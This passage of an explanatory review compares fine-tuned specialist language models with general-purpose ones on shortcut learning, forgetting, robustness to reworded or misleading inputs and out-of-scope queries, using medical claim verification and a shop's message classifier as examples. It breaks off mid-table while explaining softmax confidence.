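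*Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (June 2026) provides a clear example. Its models read a medical claim and a passage of evidence, then decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't give enough information. The claims in the SciFact dataset come from sentences in scientific papers that cite other papers, while those in the HealthVer dataset concern COVID-19 and come from real-world sources. The study fine-tuned three small open models with QLoRA, including Mistral-7B, and also fine-tuned BioLinkBERT, a smaller model pre-trained on biomedical text. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025), which were used zero-shot and have since been superseded.

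In the study's version of SciFact, all 243 training examples labelled "not enough information" have an empty evidence field, while the other 765 all contain a passage. The test set follows the same pattern, so a model can identify this label perfectly by checking whether the field contains any text, without reading the claim. This shortcut doesn't work on HealthVer, where "not enough information" examples come with passages that are on topic but inconclusive.

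The table shows the F1 score for each label and the average of these scores, called macro-F1. Mistral-7B was trained on 1,008 SciFact examples, and the GPT models had no training on either dataset.

| Model | Test set | Supports | Refutes | Not enough information | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SciFact | 86.5 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | SciFact | 86.8 | 87.7 | 82.3 | 85.6 |
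| GPT-5 | SciFact | 75.1 | 89.1 | 69.5 | 77.9 |
| Mistral-7B | HealthVer | 60.1 | 52.9 | 20.1 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4o | HealthVer | 39.7 | 56.8 | 63.1 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 | HealthVer | 15.9 | 49.4 | 61.9 | 42.4 |

Mistral-7B's macro-F1 fell by 44.0 points between the two datasets, 11.6 points more than GPT-4o's, which fell by 32.4. GPT-5's fell by 35.5 points and ended slightly below that of the fine-tuned Mistral-7B. However, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores are a poor guide to how it would perform with more. It also often avoided a definite verdict, and recognised only 8.8% of the supported claims in HealthVer.

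Mistral-7B's larger overall drop comes entirely from the "not enough information" label, where its F1 fell by 79.9 points and GPT-4o's by 19.2. On the other two labels, GPT-4o's F1 fell more, by an average of 39 points compared with 26 for Mistral-7B. The three scores aren't independent, since a model that rarely answers "not enough information" will correctly label more of the supported claims. Even so, nothing in these figures suggests that Mistral-7B became generally worse at reading evidence.

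The fine-tuned Mistral-7B's lead over GPT-4o on SciFact came from the same label. Mistral-7B matched GPT-4o on supported claims and scored 9 points lower on refuted ones, so it led only because of its perfect score on the empty fields. The difference in accuracy between the two models wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.46).

The shortcut is clearest in BioLinkBERT. After training on SciFact, it correctly labelled all 112 "not enough information" examples in the SciFact test. On HealthVer, it correctly labelled 1 of 727 such examples and marked 647 of the others as supported.

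An empty evidence field is a valid clue, because the correct answer for a claim without evidence is "not enough information". GPT-4o sometimes got these cases wrong by relying on its own knowledge. For example, it answered "refutes" when given the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol" and no evidence. The specialist models went wrong by treating missing text as almost the only sign of missing information, so they couldn't recognise an inconclusive passage.

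The study's own choice of input created the problem, although it describes the empty field as a flaw in SciFact. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), who introduced SciFact in *Fact or Fiction*, marked no evidence sentences for these claims but supplied the abstract of a cited paper with each one. When they trained their own model, they filled the gap with the sentences from that abstract that were most similar to the claim. A version given only the claim reached 44.5% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for the version also given evidence, so the wording of the claims revealed little about the correct answer.

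### Shortcut or change of domain?

*Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* argues that a change of domain can't explain the collapse, because a domain shift would hurt models in both directions. But when Mistral-7B was trained on 1,008 HealthVer examples instead, it scored slightly higher on SciFact (69.3) than on HealthVer (65.2).

GPT-4o's scores undermine this argument. GPT-4o was not trained on either dataset, yet it scored 32.4 points higher on SciFact than on HealthVer. This suggests that SciFact is a much easier test, which can hide a real loss when a model moves to it from HealthVer. The HealthVer specialist gained only 4.1 points, 28.3 fewer than GPT-4o. That comparison is rough because the specialist started 12 points ahead, but its SciFact score of 69.3 was also far below GPT-4o's 85.6.

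A better check keeps the test set fixed and changes only the training data. The study's scores allow this comparison for all four fine-tuned models:

| Model | SciFact test, trained on SciFact | SciFact test, trained on HealthVer | Loss | HealthVer test, trained on HealthVer | HealthVer test, trained on SciFact | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 88.4 | 69.3 | 19.1 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 20.8 |
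| Phi-3-mini | 86.4 | 59.2 | 27.2 | 65.1 | 36.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.8 | 37.9 | 48.9 | 53.6 | 43.2 | 10.4 |
| BioLinkBERT | 87.5 | 53.3 | 34.2 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 30.9 |

For three of the four models, training on the other dataset lowered scores by about the same amount in both directions. Qwen2.5-3B lost more in one direction, but it was the opposite of the direction that would support the argument. The shortcut inflates the SciFact scores of models trained on SciFact, so part of the loss on SciFact is the absence of that boost. Still, the asymmetry doesn't rule out domain shift.

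Other papers give good reasons to expect such a shift. According to *MultiVerS* (2021), which describes an earlier claim-checking system, SciFact's claims each state a single fact, and people wrote the refuted ones by negating true claims. HealthVer's claims can be complex, and its refuted claims occurred naturally. *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024) calls HealthVer's claims more challenging than those in other datasets.

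GPT-4o's low score on HealthVer doesn't reflect difficulty alone either, since BioLinkBERT reached 81.9 there after training on all 10,590 examples. GPT-4o probably lost some points because it didn't know where HealthVer's annotators drew the line between weak support and no support. The shortcut therefore explains the collapse on one label very well, but the rest of the drop comes from a mix of harder claims, a new domain and different labelling habits.

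### Generalists use shortcuts too

Models also learn shortcuts in pre-training, so avoiding fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large image-and-text models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best models of the time often relied on them. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped the models resist patterns missing from the training data, although their overall performance fell.

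Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, used a method designed to break false associations to fine-tune models of about 3 billion weights for logic and cause-and-effect questions. With only 100 training examples, these models could outperform larger language models on both reference and shifted data. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a shortcut as well as create one, depending on which associations the training data rewards.

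One experiment suggests that fine-tuning ties a model more closely to the patterns in its examples than putting solved examples in the prompt does. In *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, Yin, He and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on problems that contain a hidden simplification, such as an arithmetic expression in which most terms are multiplied by zero. The small model Qwen1.5-1.8B solved 89.9% of new expressions of this kind after fine-tuning, and 63.4% with solved examples in the prompt instead. The fine-tuned model lost this lead on expressions from a different distribution, where it solved 32.1% and the prompted model solved 34.5%.

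Some of the other results probably occurred because the model stopped giving usable answers. On true-or-false logic problems, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 0.1%, while guessing would get about half of them right.

### Distortion of good features

Fine-tuning can damage a model even when the training data contains no shortcut. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explained how by comparing full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pre-trained network and trains only a new output layer. They analysed a simple model:

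f(x) = vᵀBx

The matrix B turns the input x into features, and the output layer v combines them into an answer. The damage happens in four steps.

1. Pre-training has made B good, but v starts with random values, so the first answers are far off.
2. For a training example with correct answer y, the squared error is (vᵀBx − y)², and its gradient with respect to B is 2(vᵀBx − y)vxᵀ. A large error therefore produces a large change in B, although B wasn't at fault.
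3. The factor xᵀ limits the change to directions that the training inputs cover. If a direction u is at right angles to every training input, xᵀu = 0 and the features for u stay as they were.
4. The output layer settles on values that suit the altered features. Inputs from the uncovered directions still produce the old features, which no longer match it.

Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and the pre-trained network has one feature that computes this sum. The ideal output weight is 1, but it starts at 2. In every training example, x₂ is 0. Linear probing lowers the output weight to 1, which makes the model right for all inputs.

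Fine-tuning lowers both the output weight and the feature's weight on x₁. With very small steps, they stop at about 1.82 and 0.55. Their product is 1, so the model's output is correct on every training example. But the feature's weight on x₂ is still 1, so for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 the model outputs 1.82 instead of 1.

Kumar and colleagues proved that this is a general problem in their simple model. If the pre-trained features are perfect and the new data extends beyond the directions in the training data, outside some special cases linear probing makes no error on the new data, while fine-tuning from a random output layer makes some error throughout training. Stopping earlier therefore doesn't solve the problem.

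They then tested real image models on ten shifts. Fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on reference data, averaging 85.1% against 82.9%, but less accurate on shifted data, averaging 59.3% against 66.2%. The gap was largest when models trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings, where fine-tuning scored 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%. Even when the researchers used the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

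Fine-tuning did better on two of the ten shifted datasets, both of which were close copies of the original test set. On one of them, CIFAR-10.1, it scored 92.3% against 82.7%. It could also do better when the pre-trained features were poor. The theory therefore predicts that fine-tuning will do worse mainly when the base model is good and the shift is large.

Direct measurements of the features support the explanation, though less strongly. On a dataset of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of reference images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of reference images moved more, as predicted, but those of shifted images moved almost as far, whereas in the simple model features don't move at all in directions the fine-tuning data doesn't cover. Training the output layer first and then the whole network, a remedy the theory suggests,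 moved the features far less.

It's uncertain how much of this applies to language models. The theory fits Awadalla and colleagues' finding that models with a new output layer were less robust when they had few training examples. BioLinkBERT, which had a new output layer, also fell further between SciFact and HealthVer than Mistral-7B did (56.0 points against 44.0), although the two models differ in many other ways. But a random output layer can't have caused Mistral-7B's 44-point fall, because the model wrote its labels using its existing output layer and the change LoRA adds to the weights starts at zero.

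### Forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of skills that the new training doesn't use. It can be severe even when the original weights stay frozen, because the matrices added for fine-tuning change how the model processes every input. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two small models, Gemma and Qwen3, that were trained to plan the use of software tools. On 100 general multiple-choice questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 84% to 67% and Qwen3's from 75% to 46%. After fine-tuning, Gemma missed 21 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 4 it had previously missed.

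Fine-tuning a model on classification seems to particularly damage its ability to write. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on one task and tested them on others. Training on classification cut scores on summarising and question-writing by 61.4% on average. Training on writing tasks left classification scores unchanged, but the untuned model's classification scores were already at chance level, so they had little room to fall.

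The training method strongly affects how brittle a model becomes. All the specialists discussed so far learned through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with both methods in *Retaining by Doing*. For supervised training, they used correct answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy on the trained task, then the average change on other tasks, in percentage points.

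| Trained task | Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

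Supervised training did better on instruction following, but it caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then did not reach the same score on the trained task.

Chen and colleagues also tested which part of reinforcement learning protects old skills. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the base model made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm learned less but, in most cases, forgot roughly as little. Supervised training on answers the model wrote before training began still caused severe forgetting, but regenerating those answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it. The protection therefore seems to come from training on the model's own current answers.

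### What predicts forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed that forgetting depends on how far the tuned model's outputs move from the base model's. They measured the distance on prompts from the new task, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) ln[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the tuned model's probability, and the sum covers all possible answers. The sum is zero if the two models behave identically, and it becomes large when the tuned model almost never gives answers that the base model often gave.

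Two fine-tuned models can be equally correct but diverge from their base model by very different amounts. Suppose the base model answers 2 + 2 with "4" half the time and "four" the other half. If supervised training on a teacher's answers makes it write "four" 99% of the time, the divergence is about 1.6. Reinforcement learning that accepts either form doesn't favor one over the other, so the divergence can stay at zero.

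Shenfeld and colleagues first tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, so any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. The divergence on digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in the network's internal activations explained 52% to 55%.

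A further test supports the view that drifting from the starting point causes forgetting. The researchers worked out which set of correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, then used supervised training on those labels. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training can therefore preserve old skills if its target answers are close to what the model would already produce.

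The relationship is weaker in language models. For Qwen 2.5 3B, which learned mathematics, chemistry and tool use in separate experiments, the divergence explained 71% of the variation. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that, after training on school mathematics, scores for safety and helpfulness also fell as the divergence grew, though larger models lost less.

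Chen and colleagues found that a larger divergence didn't always go with more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship on models that had learned new facts. It held on one dataset, but on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, a larger divergence often went with less forgetting of instruction-following skills. Each of these correlations is based on only six results, so they are a reason for caution about the relationship but don't disprove it.

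The divergence also doesn't explain how a model loses old skills. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. Supervised training taught the model the task faster but disrupted more of the circuits behind its earlier skills. The change in outputs alone didn't fully predict the forgetting.

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer one possible mechanism in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*. They studied a simple classifier that can express each of two answers in several wordings and always outputs the wording with the highest score. Supervised training on a teacher who prefers one wording raises that wording's score. If the preference is stronger for one answer than for the other, the favoured wording of the wrong answer can outscore every wording of the correct one on some inputs.

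Liang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning a model on correctly labelled examples causes errors on an old task it had mastered. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point causes none. The proof covers a linear classifier with fixed features. The shop's specialist has exactly one wording for each label, so it should be less prone to this problem than a model that writes full replies.

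Reinforcement learning alone may not prevent forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models learned a series of tasks with little forgetting when the researchers combined reinforcement learning, a large pre-trained model and LoRA. Removing any one of the three caused severe forgetting.

Most of these experiments measure skills on other tasks, and losing those skills doesn't necessarily hurt the specialist on new data for its own task. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on five tasks and tested it on datasets from other domains. The fine-tuned model did worse than the untuned one at writing summaries and questions, better at detecting paraphrases and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and about equally well on sentiment.

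Yang and colleagues suggest that a short, fixed list of labels carries over to new domains more easily than a style of writing does. That would help a message classifier, but the pattern doesn't always hold. Sun and Dredze used many of the same datasets with OLMo-1B and found that training on one set of paraphrases made the model worse on others.

### Losing the ability to learn from a prompt

A generalist that struggles with new data can often improve if the user adds a few solved examples to the prompt. Fine-tuning can stop this from working. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, untuned Llama-2-7B generally improved with more examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on 2,000 to 6,000 examples, it gained little from examples in the prompt and often did worse with them than without. If the shop's specialist behaved the same way, adding twenty labelled phone transcripts to its prompt might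 not help it with phone calls.

A likely reason is that training examples without demonstrations give the model no practice at learning from demonstrations in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) analysed a simplified version of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of its input. Some of the weight matrices in attention determine which earlier tokens matter, and the value matrix determines what information the model takes from them. They showed that fine-tuning all of these matrices can harm in-context learning, while changing only the value matrix improved zero-shot performance and left in-context learning intact.

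Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using the facts it is being taught. *New News* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented news items. In some runs, as a model got better at answering questions about the news from memory, it got worse at answering them when the news was in the prompt. The paper calls this the "curse of overexposure" and suggests that repeated training on the items harms the circuit the model uses to read them from the prompt.

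Fine-tuned models can still handle some changes to the prompt, however. Sun and Dredze found that they performed about as well with a plainly worded instruction they hadn't seen in training as with the prompt format they were trained on.

Putting solved examples into the training prompts can preserve a model's in-context learning ability, but the choice of examples matters. Lee and colleagues found that training with examples from the target task mainly helped on that task and weakened in-context learning on others. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested four open models on translating text, writing database queries and converting sentences into formal commands. Models trained with random examples gained little from relevant ones later. Models that always saw similar examples tended to copy the examples' answers and did worse on inputs with no close match. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples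 during training avoided both problems.

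## How do the two kinds of model cope with reworded and altered inputs?

Early medical studies found specialist models more sensitive to wording than general ones, but the models they compared also differed in other parts of their training. In a 2026 study that paired medical models with similar general ones, the differences were small and neither kind was consistently more sensitive. Misleading additions to the input can do far more damage than rewording, and they affect both kinds of model.

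What a model should do with an altered input depends on whether the correct answer has changed. Suppose the shop receives a message about some headphones:

| Change | Message | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I want a refund for my headphones" | Refund |
| Harmless rewording | "Can I have my money back for these headphones?" | Refund |
| Change of meaning | "I don't want a refund for my headphones, just tell me when they'll arrive" | Delivery |
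| Change chosen to cause an error | "I want a refund for my headphones, which the courier brought on Tuesday" | Refund |

The last message is a natural sentence, but it counts as an attack if someone tried many additions and kept this one because it made the classifier output "delivery".

A contrast set tests a model with small edits that change the correct answer. Stability under rewording isn't enough to show that a model copes well, because a model that labelled every message "refund" would be perfectly stable. Contrast sets also expose shortcuts. *Robustness in Large Language Models* gives the example of models that treat words like "no" and "never" as a sign that two sentences contradict each other.

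### The 2024 findings on clinical models

*Generalist Embedding Models Are Better at Short-Context Clinical Semantic Search* (Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 embedding models, which give similar texts similar lists of numbers. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo wrote ten rewordings of each of 100 descriptions from ICD-10-CM, the diagnosis codes US hospitals use for billing. Each model then matched every rewording to the description whose list was closest to its own.

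The best general model, jina-embeddings-v2-base-en, found the right code for 84.0% of the rewordings, compared with 64.4% for the best clinical model, ClinicalBERT. The three best general models all matched "heart deterioration" to heart failure, while the three best clinical models each picked a different wrong code. Some of ChatGPT's rewordings were poor, such as "conference for contraceptive oversight" for an appointment about contraception, but every model was tested on the same ones.

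The leading general models had been trained specifically to compare sentences, so medical training probably wasn't the main reason for the gap. General models without that training did about as well as clinical models of similar design: BERT scored 52.1% and BioBERT 50.5%, Longformer 48.6% and its clinical version 46.9%, and BigBird 36.0% and its clinical version 38.2%. ClinicalBERT beat all of these general models. PubMedBERT, a medical model, scored 48.9%, but a version trained further on MS MARCO, a general collection of search questions and passages, scored 78.1%. All these models are small and old, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

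Later in 2024, Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues varied the instruction instead of the text to be analysed (*Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*). Twelve medical professionals wrote their own instructions for 16 tasks, such as predicting from a patient's notes whether the patient would die in hospital. The study paired three clinical models with general ones: Asclepius and Clinical Camel with versions of Llama 2 Chat, and MedAlpaca with Alpaca.

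For some combinations of model and task, the best and worst instructions differed by as much as 0.6 in AUROC, which is more than the 0.5 gap between random guessing and a perfect score. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues called the clinical models "especially brittle", but their detailed results are more mixed. Clinical Camel varied a lot in extracting information from notes, but Asclepius seemed to vary least of all the models. Alpaca, one of the general models, did badly throughout.

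A model can also fail this kind of test because it never learned to follow instructions. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Meditron-7B failed almost completely on structured clinical questions. It had further training on medical text but, unlike the four general models in the comparison, none in following instructions.

### Matched medical models in 2026

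In the most careful comparison so far, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They had GPT-4o-mini reword 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets, MedQA and DiagnosisQA, ten times each. They checked that the meaning had survived using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, two further language models and a clinician, and kept 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings.

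Their main measure is the share of rewordings that change a model's answer. For a question p with a set V of accepted rewordings, it is

MVS(p) = (number of rewordings in V whose answer differs from the answer to p) / (number of rewordings in V)

The table gives the average for four matched pairs, with the models' weights at 16-bit precision. Lower is better.

| General model | Medical model | DiagnosisQA, general | DiagnosisQA, medical | MedQA, general | MedQA, medical |
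|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MedQwen2.5-7B | 10% | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | MedLLaMA3-8B | 3% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | BioMistral-7B | 13% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Biomedical | 9% | 8% | 14% | 12% |

Neither kind of model was consistently steadier. Alkaeed and colleagues ran their significance tests on seven model pairs, using weights compressed to 4 bits. Only one of the 14 comparisons was significant. In that comparison, MedQwen2.5-7B changed its answers on MedQA more often than Qwen2.5-7B did (p = 0.02). With 14 tests at the usual 5% threshold, at least one significant result would turn up by chance about half the time.

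Compression sometimes affected stability as much as medical training did. On MedQA, it raised MedLLaMA3-8B's rate of changed answers from 10% to 16%. It also made the medical Qwen3 model, which had been more stable than its general-purpose counterpart on that dataset, the less stable of the two.

Low averages can hide a lot of instability. With compressed weights, models got one version of a question right and another wrong for between 15% and 37% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Recasting the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones did the most harm, while expanding abbreviations did little.

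A medical model was the steadiest of the five tested in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked each model whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the cases, changing the patient's gender or making the tone more colourful or more anxious. To exclude rewrites that might have changed a case medically, they repeated the analysis on cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation before and after the rewrite.

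On those cases, accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points for MedGemma-27B, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. However, MedGemma had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, so its accuracy had the least room to fall. GPT-4o had the highest, at 91.7%. Gourabathina and colleagues didn't include Gemma 3, MedGemma's general counterpart, so MedGemma's stability may not come from its medical training.

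Other results that seem to favour generalists mostly reflect model size. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) presented medical questions in seven formats, such as with the options reordered, with Roman numerals, or with no options. GPT-5-mini answered 58.0% of questions correctly in all seven formats, GPT-OSS-120B 54.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 45.6%. Three medical models with 4 to 8 billion weights scored between 3.3% and 12.9%.

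Requiring a correct answer in all seven formats magnifies differences in accuracy. If errors in the formats were independent, a model with 90% accuracy in each would get all seven right for 48% of questions, and one with 60% accuracy would do so for 3%. Cocchieri and colleagues themselves conclude that reliability grows with size and that medical specialisation does not improve it.

Most of these studies used a language model to write the rewordings, which may make the tests too easy. *Brittlebench* (2026) found such paraphrases fairly harmless on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and they sometimes raised the scores of open models, possibly because a language model tidies and standardises whatever it rewrites. Its paraphrases may therefore be easier to handle than the less tidy messages that customers type on their phones.

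*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* tests generalists on a task like the shop's. Typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by only 1.3 points, but lowered that of other competitive generalists by between 6.9 and 26 points. Putting everything in lower case made no difference. The study used a single random set of typos and tested no fine-tuned models.

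### When the correct answer changes

Arithmetic problems make good contrast sets because a computer can calculate the correct answer to each altered problem. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in word problems but kept the solution method the same.

In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. A language model turns this into a formula, a + a/d, with a = 48 and d = 2, and the program checks that the formula gives the known answer, 72. The language model then proposes new values, a = 30 and d = 5, and the program calculates the new answer, 36. Finally, the language model lists the phrases to replace, such as "half as many" with "a fifth as many". The program makes the replacements and checks the result.

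The researchers tested three open general-purpose models on three sets of school-level problems. The table shows accuracy on two of these sets, MAWPS and GSM8K. The GSM8K problems are longer and more varied than those in MAWPS.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
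| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |

The two columns for each dataset don't cover the same problems. Barker and colleagues altered only problems that GPT-OSS had solved, and on GSM8K 732 of those 1,885 problems passed all the checks. This selection explains how scores on MAWPS could rise after the change. On the third set, MultiArith, all three models scored at least 98% with the new numbers.

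The paper reports drops of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K, measured from a starting score of 100%, which is correct only for GPT-OSS. The other two models had probably failed some of the original problems, so their real drops are likely smaller. Even GPT-OSS might have missed a few originals if tested again, and some errors may come from cut-off answers or faulty rewrites that passed the checks. Still, GPT-OSS got about one in eight altered problems wrong after solving all the originals, so broad training doesn't guarantee a stable problem-solving method, at least in open models of this kind.

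The test included no model fine-tuned for arithmetic, so it can't show whether one would have done worse. On HANS, where swapping two words can also change the correct answer, Mosbach and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for fine-tuned models.

### Misleading changes

Adding false information lowers accuracy more than rewording does. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), rewording medical questions in everyday language lowered the average accuracy of four small general-purpose models by 1.4 points, while inserting false content lowered it by 7.2. GPT-4.1 Nano's accuracy didn't drop with everyday language but fell 8.0 points with false content.

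*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared three general-purpose models with two sizes of MedGemma on 1,273 MedQA questions. Some tests changed the question itself, either by adding a wrong suggestion, such as a colleague favouring an incorrect answer, or by replacing wrong options with more plausible wrong ones. Others let the model answer first, then added a wrong suggestion or a misleading passage. The table shows average accuracy in percent for each type of test.

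| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | MedGemma 27B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 92.5 | 90.5 | 91.2 | 84.7 | 64.2 |
| Wrong suggestion in the question | 92.1 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 78.8 | 53.1 |
| More plausible wrong options | 81.9 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 74.3 | 56.1 |
| Wrong suggestion after the answer | 89.5 | 87.0 | 48.6 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Misleading passage after the answer | 61.7 | 50.1 | 45.6 | 56.9 | 40.0 |

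The specialist models were more vulnerable than the generalists to some changes but not to others. When the question included a wrong suggestion, the generalists' accuracy barely changed, but MedGemma 27B lost about 6 percentage points and MedGemma 4B about 11. Every model lost about an eighth of its original accuracy when the wrong options were made more plausible. When a wrong suggestion came in a follow-up message, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 43 points and MedGemma 27B lost 16. Claude's accuracy fell to 13.5% when a misleading passage was presented as the result of a database search.

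Newer models have since replaced all three generalists and may resist such pressure better. The difference between the two MedGemma models also suggests that size explains part of the result. Manczak and colleagues didn't test the general Gemma models that MedGemma is based on.

Irrelevant remarks can mislead a model even when nobody intends them to. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added irrelevant statements to medical exam questions, such as ones that used a clinical word in an everyday sense. This lowered accuracy by up to 17.9%. Medical fine-tuning didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

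Small changes in ordinary wording can sharply lower a robot-control model's success rate. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) searched for such changes and found that one model, π0.5, succeeded in 100% of trials when told to "fire up the stove" but in only 6% when told to "turn on the stove". This was one of the largest differences in the search, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewording causes failure.

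### Does training on paraphrases help?

One way to make a model more robust to altered inputs is to add altered copies of the training examples, each with its correct answer. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) tested this on models that write computer programs. On unaltered prompts, the base models solved 26.1% of tasks at the first attempt. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 30.9%, and fine-tuning on altered prompts raised it to 29.9%, 1 point less. When the test prompts were altered too, the models trained on altered prompts were the most robust. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the models more robust than their base models, so specialising does not always make a model more fragile.

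Such a gain may be limited to the kinds of alteration used in training. A classifier trained on polite and casual versions of each message could still fail on typos. The shop could check this by training without one kind of alteration and then testing on it.

Some evidence suggests that the benefit can extend to text unlike the training data. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) trained LoRA models to write summaries, using a method that targets the part of a summary whose meaning shifts most when the prompt is altered. After training on news articles, these models also handled altered prompts on biomedical papers better than models trained with competing methods. PubMedBERT's improvement from 48.9% to 78.1% is further evidence, since it came from training on general search questions rather than on reworded diagnoses.

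Adding only paraphrases to the training data could also teach a model to ignore small changes that matter, such as the "don't" in "I don't want a refund", because paraphrasing leaves the label the same. Adding contrast pairs, in which the edited message has a new label, penalizes the model during training for ignoring the difference.

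## What happens when a query falls outside the specialist's task?

A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to give an out-of-scope query one of those labels, and it often does so with high confidence. A rejection rule can catch many of these queries, but it also rejects some valid ones. On the best-known test, a general-purpose model caught far more out-of-scope queries than a fine-tuned classifier with a simple rule, but a better rule removes most of that difference.

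### Why the classifier always picks a label

Suppose the shop's specialist had only three labels: refund, delivery and account access. For each message, the network computes a raw score z for every label. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

The classifier outputs the label with the largest p, and people usually read that p as the classifier's confidence. If someone writes "Are you hiring in Leeds?", the first pair of columns below shows a plausible result, because place names are common in delivery messages. The second pair shows the result when every raw score is 10 lower, and the third when every raw score is twice as large.

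| Label | Score | Softmax | Score, 10 lower | Softmax | Score, doubled | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1.0 | 4.6% | −9.0 | 4.6% | 2.0 | 0.2% |
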